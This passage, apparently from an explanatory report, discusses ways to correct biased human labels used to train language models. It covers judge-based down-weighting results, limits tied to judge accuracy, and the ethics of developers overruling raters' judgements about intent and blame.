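| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. In the second row, the ordinary model amplified the bias in the labels, almost never giving the unbiased answer even though a quarter of the labels favoured it. Down-weighting didn't significantly reduce the model's score on TruthfulQA.

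The result depends on how well the judging model detects the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, down-weighting raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type to find cases where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for them. Many fine-tuned models also have an intent gap, so a judge might fail to flag a label that reflects the side-effect effect. The developer should test the judge on anchors before using its weights.

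The results also depend on what the judge assesses. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the method failed when the weight depended only on whether the situation was likely to cause bias (9.4% unbiased answers). It worked when the weight depended on the choice itself (54.6%), though the test had only 21 questions. For intent, this suggests giving less weight to choices that assign intent without evidence, rather than to every pair about a bad outcome. When a rater resists the bias in a case likely to cause it, that choice is the label the model should learn from. If no rater resists it, down-weighting leaves the model little to learn from, and any tendency it had from pretraining will probably remain.

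These methods were all tested on other kinds of judgement: toxicity for jury learning, offensive language for reweighting, style for counterfactual pairs, and reasoning and decision-making problems for down-weighting. The size of the improvements is therefore a poor guide to how much any method would reduce an asymmetry in blame or intent. The layer patching by Raimondi and colleagues did target the intent gap, but it changes the model rather than the labels.

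### Whose values the correction serves

Correcting labels can mean overruling the people who gave them. Raters may have said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because they believe it. If a developer changes the label, or gives it almost no weight, the model learns the developer's view of intent, but the developer can still say that the model learned from people. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide what someone's true preference was.

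They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for errors of logic. It is somewhat convincing for the outcome effect, because most people blame a lucky and an unlucky person equally when comparing the two. It is much weaker for the side-effect effect, where experiments have shown that people judge the two cases differently but not that they are wrong to do so.

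Another reply is that leaving the labels alone is also a choice about whose values count. Gordon and colleagues point out that majority voting already overrides minority views, usually without anyone deciding that it should. They want developers to choose openly whose judgements a classifier follows, because no single classifier can satisfy people who disagree. This is a good argument for making the choice explicit, but it does not justify any particular correction. A rule written by a company may have far fewer supporters than the majority view it replaces.

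Developers can reduce the problem by publishing the correction rule and keeping the original labels, so that others can see what changed and undo it. They can also let raters supply the anchors, by showing them the harmful and helpful versions of a story together and asking whether the two deserve different labels. If most raters treat the two alike, the developer can correct the original labels towards a standard that the raters accept. If most still call the harm intentional and the help unintentional, a developer who imposes a different rule has to admit that it is not the raters' own.
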